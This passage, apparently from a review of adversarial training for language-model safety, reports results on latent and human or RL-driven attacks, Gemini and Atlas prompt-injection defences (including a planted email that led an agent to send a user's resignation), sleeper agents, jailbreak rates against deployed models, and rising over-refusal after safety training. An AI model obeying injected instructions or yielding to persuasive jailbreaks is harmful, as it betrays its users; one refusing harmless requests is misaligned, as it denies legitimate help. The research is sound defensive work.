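| CAPO + WARDEN | 12.1% | 5.0% | 47.5% |
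| MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| MixAT + WARDEN | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The CAT and MixAT rows use the version that learns T, and the CAPO row uses the version that recalculates it. MixAT was the most robust method even without reweighting, so training on both rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings seems to help.

With CAPO, WARDEN almost halved average attack success, but the model then failed more than half of the simple, harmless requests (last column). On Llama-3-8B, one version of CAT with WARDEN reduced attack success to zero but also lowered the score on harmless requests to 65%. Another version kept that score at 100% but reduced attack success only from 6.3% to 4.5%.

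Small differences in these results are unreliable because the tests used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Repeating CAT training can also change the results more than adding WARDEN does. On Llama-3-8B, the publicly released CAT model had an average attack success rate of 1.3%, while the one that Zhang and colleagues trained with the same public code had 6.3%. The original model, with no adversarial training, had 5.0%.

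The attacks were also general-purpose, not designed for WARDEN. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke most of the defences they tested, so a rate of 0% on 40 requests is not strong evidence of robustness.

### Latent attacks without a fixed target

A latent opponent that always aims for the same sort of harmful answer may prepare the model for only that kind of failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, have the opponent learn many directions at once, without specifying any harmful answers:

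1. Add each direction, at a fixed strength, to the activations of an early layer.
2. Measure the average change that it causes in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests.
3. Put these average changes side by side in a matrix, and adjust the directions to increase the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

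If two average changes have lengths of 3 and 4, the nuclear norm is 7 when they are at right angles and 5 when they point the same way. Maximising the norm therefore favours changes that are large and different from one another. A direction that affects each request differently scores poorly, because its changes partly cancel in the average. Chen and colleagues found directions that led the model to comply in different styles, including role play, computer code and other languages.

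They compared the method with targeted latent training and with DAT, another latent method from 2026, which also generates its own adversarial prompts. The harm scores below come from an automated judge and are averages over seven attacks. The refusal columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, harm | Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | Llama-3-8B, harm | Llama-3-8B, refusals | Mistral-7B, harm | Mistral-7B, refusals |
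|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

The target-free method had the lowest average harm score on all three models. Much of its lead came from its resistance to an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. On Qwen, targeted training lowered the harm score for that attack from 23.3 to 19.9, while the target-free method lowered it to 6.3.

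Variety among the learned directions seems to explain the gain. Chen and colleagues picked the 64 that differed most out of 512, and training on these worked as well as training on all 512. Training on refusals without an adversary fitted the data fastest but left the model much more vulnerable.

Over-refusal still roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral. It could be higher in ordinary use, because the training data included 1,000 prompts from a separate part of the collection of borderline requests used for the test.

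Another group also found that latent training makes models less useful. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the method of Sheshadri and colleagues with one that shifts selected internal features while the model answers. Latent training reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the feature method kept the model markedly more useful. Users can also adjust the strength of the feature method later, whereas changing the balance between safety and usefulness after latent training requires retraining. As the feature method made models safer, their ability to follow instructions generally declined, roughly linearly.

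Adversarial training adds little or no computation when the model answers, while many of the alternatives need extra computation for every query. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give this low overhead as a reason why defences that retrain the model are so common. However, developers have to retrain each model separately.

### Human and trained attackers

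In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used people as the adversary. They wanted a story-writing model that would almost never describe someone getting hurt, so they trained a classifier to reject such passages. Contractors then looked for passages describing injuries that the classifier missed, using a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers added these passages to the classifier's training data.

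On ordinary stories, filtering with the original classifier had already reduced the rate of injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. The benefit of adversarial training therefore showed mainly in the average time attackers needed to find a mistake, which rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories did not suffer. But a patient attacker could still succeed in less than an hour, so the classifier was far less reliable than the researchers wanted.

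Having people write attacks is slow and expensive, so later projects train language models to write them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu and colleagues train one model to both write adversarial prompts and answer them. A separate judge model decides which side wins, and reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles, so the attacks adapt as the defence improves. They report that this produces more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, and better robustness than training a defender against a fixed attacker.

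They also prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives safe answers to every prompt. This guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium. Simultaneous gradient steps do not reach one even in the xy game described earlier, and new opponents still beat the Go program after nine rounds of attack and defence.

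*Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) tested models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. Without a defence, larger models were not consistently more robust, and giving the attacker more computation steadily raised attack success. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn a defence and often coped better with new kinds of attack. When the computation for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed more computation to succeed as often, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore had the advantage at the sizes tested, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

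Adversarial training also does not reliably remove a behaviour deliberately planted in a model, as Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

### Prompt injection

AI agents that read email or browse the web are especially exposed to prompt injections because they process so much text that their users did not write. The agent should usually ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the task rather than refuse, because the user's own request is harmless.

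Google used adversarial training for this in 2025. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues describe automated attacks that keep adapting to the current model and try, for instance, to make an agent send private information to a stranger. Google trained Gemini on examples of these attacks, teaching it to complete the user's original task. This made the attacks less successful without noticeably harming the model's general abilities, but it did not stop them all. The researchers also warn that more capable models are not necessarily more secure, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following hidden ones.

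In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker that wrote injections. The attacker could try an injection in a simulation, study how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the injection before submitting it. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked and released the new version.

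OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's reasoning and use far more computation. But the published account gives little data on how much robustness improved, and the company expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be completely solved.

In November, the US government's standards agency, NIST (2026), published a draft classification of attacks and defences that focuses on agentic systems. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

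### Deployed models under automated attack

Measuring attack success is harder for text than for images, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show that automated judges often label answers harmful even when they would be useless to a criminal. They use this finding to train a model to avoid all harmful-looking answers but, if an attack gets through, to give a useless one rather than a practical one. A success rate can therefore overstate the danger, and two models with the same rate may differ in how much usable help they give.

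In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to limit such errors by using five judge models from different companies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the apparent successes in one set of attacks and 93.8% in another. The judges also differed in strictness, with one rating 66.5% of all the answers they reviewed as harmful and another 20.0%.

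Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored language model wrote most of the attacks, without help from human experts:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting that explores several versions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both of these together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

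Fixed disguises hardly worked any more, but attacks that adapted to the model's replies still succeeded fairly often, usually after one or two rewrites. Success also varied by topic. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewrite worked on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation.

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from answering less often. Under the repeated rewriting attack, it replied to 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among the prompts they answered, the attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The large differences between the models under persuasion remained.

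The attacks had their highest success rate against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, but this does not prove that it is the least robust. Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacking model, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the increase. The attacks also went through each model's normal interface, so the results measure the whole deployed system and cannot show how much adversarial training contributed.
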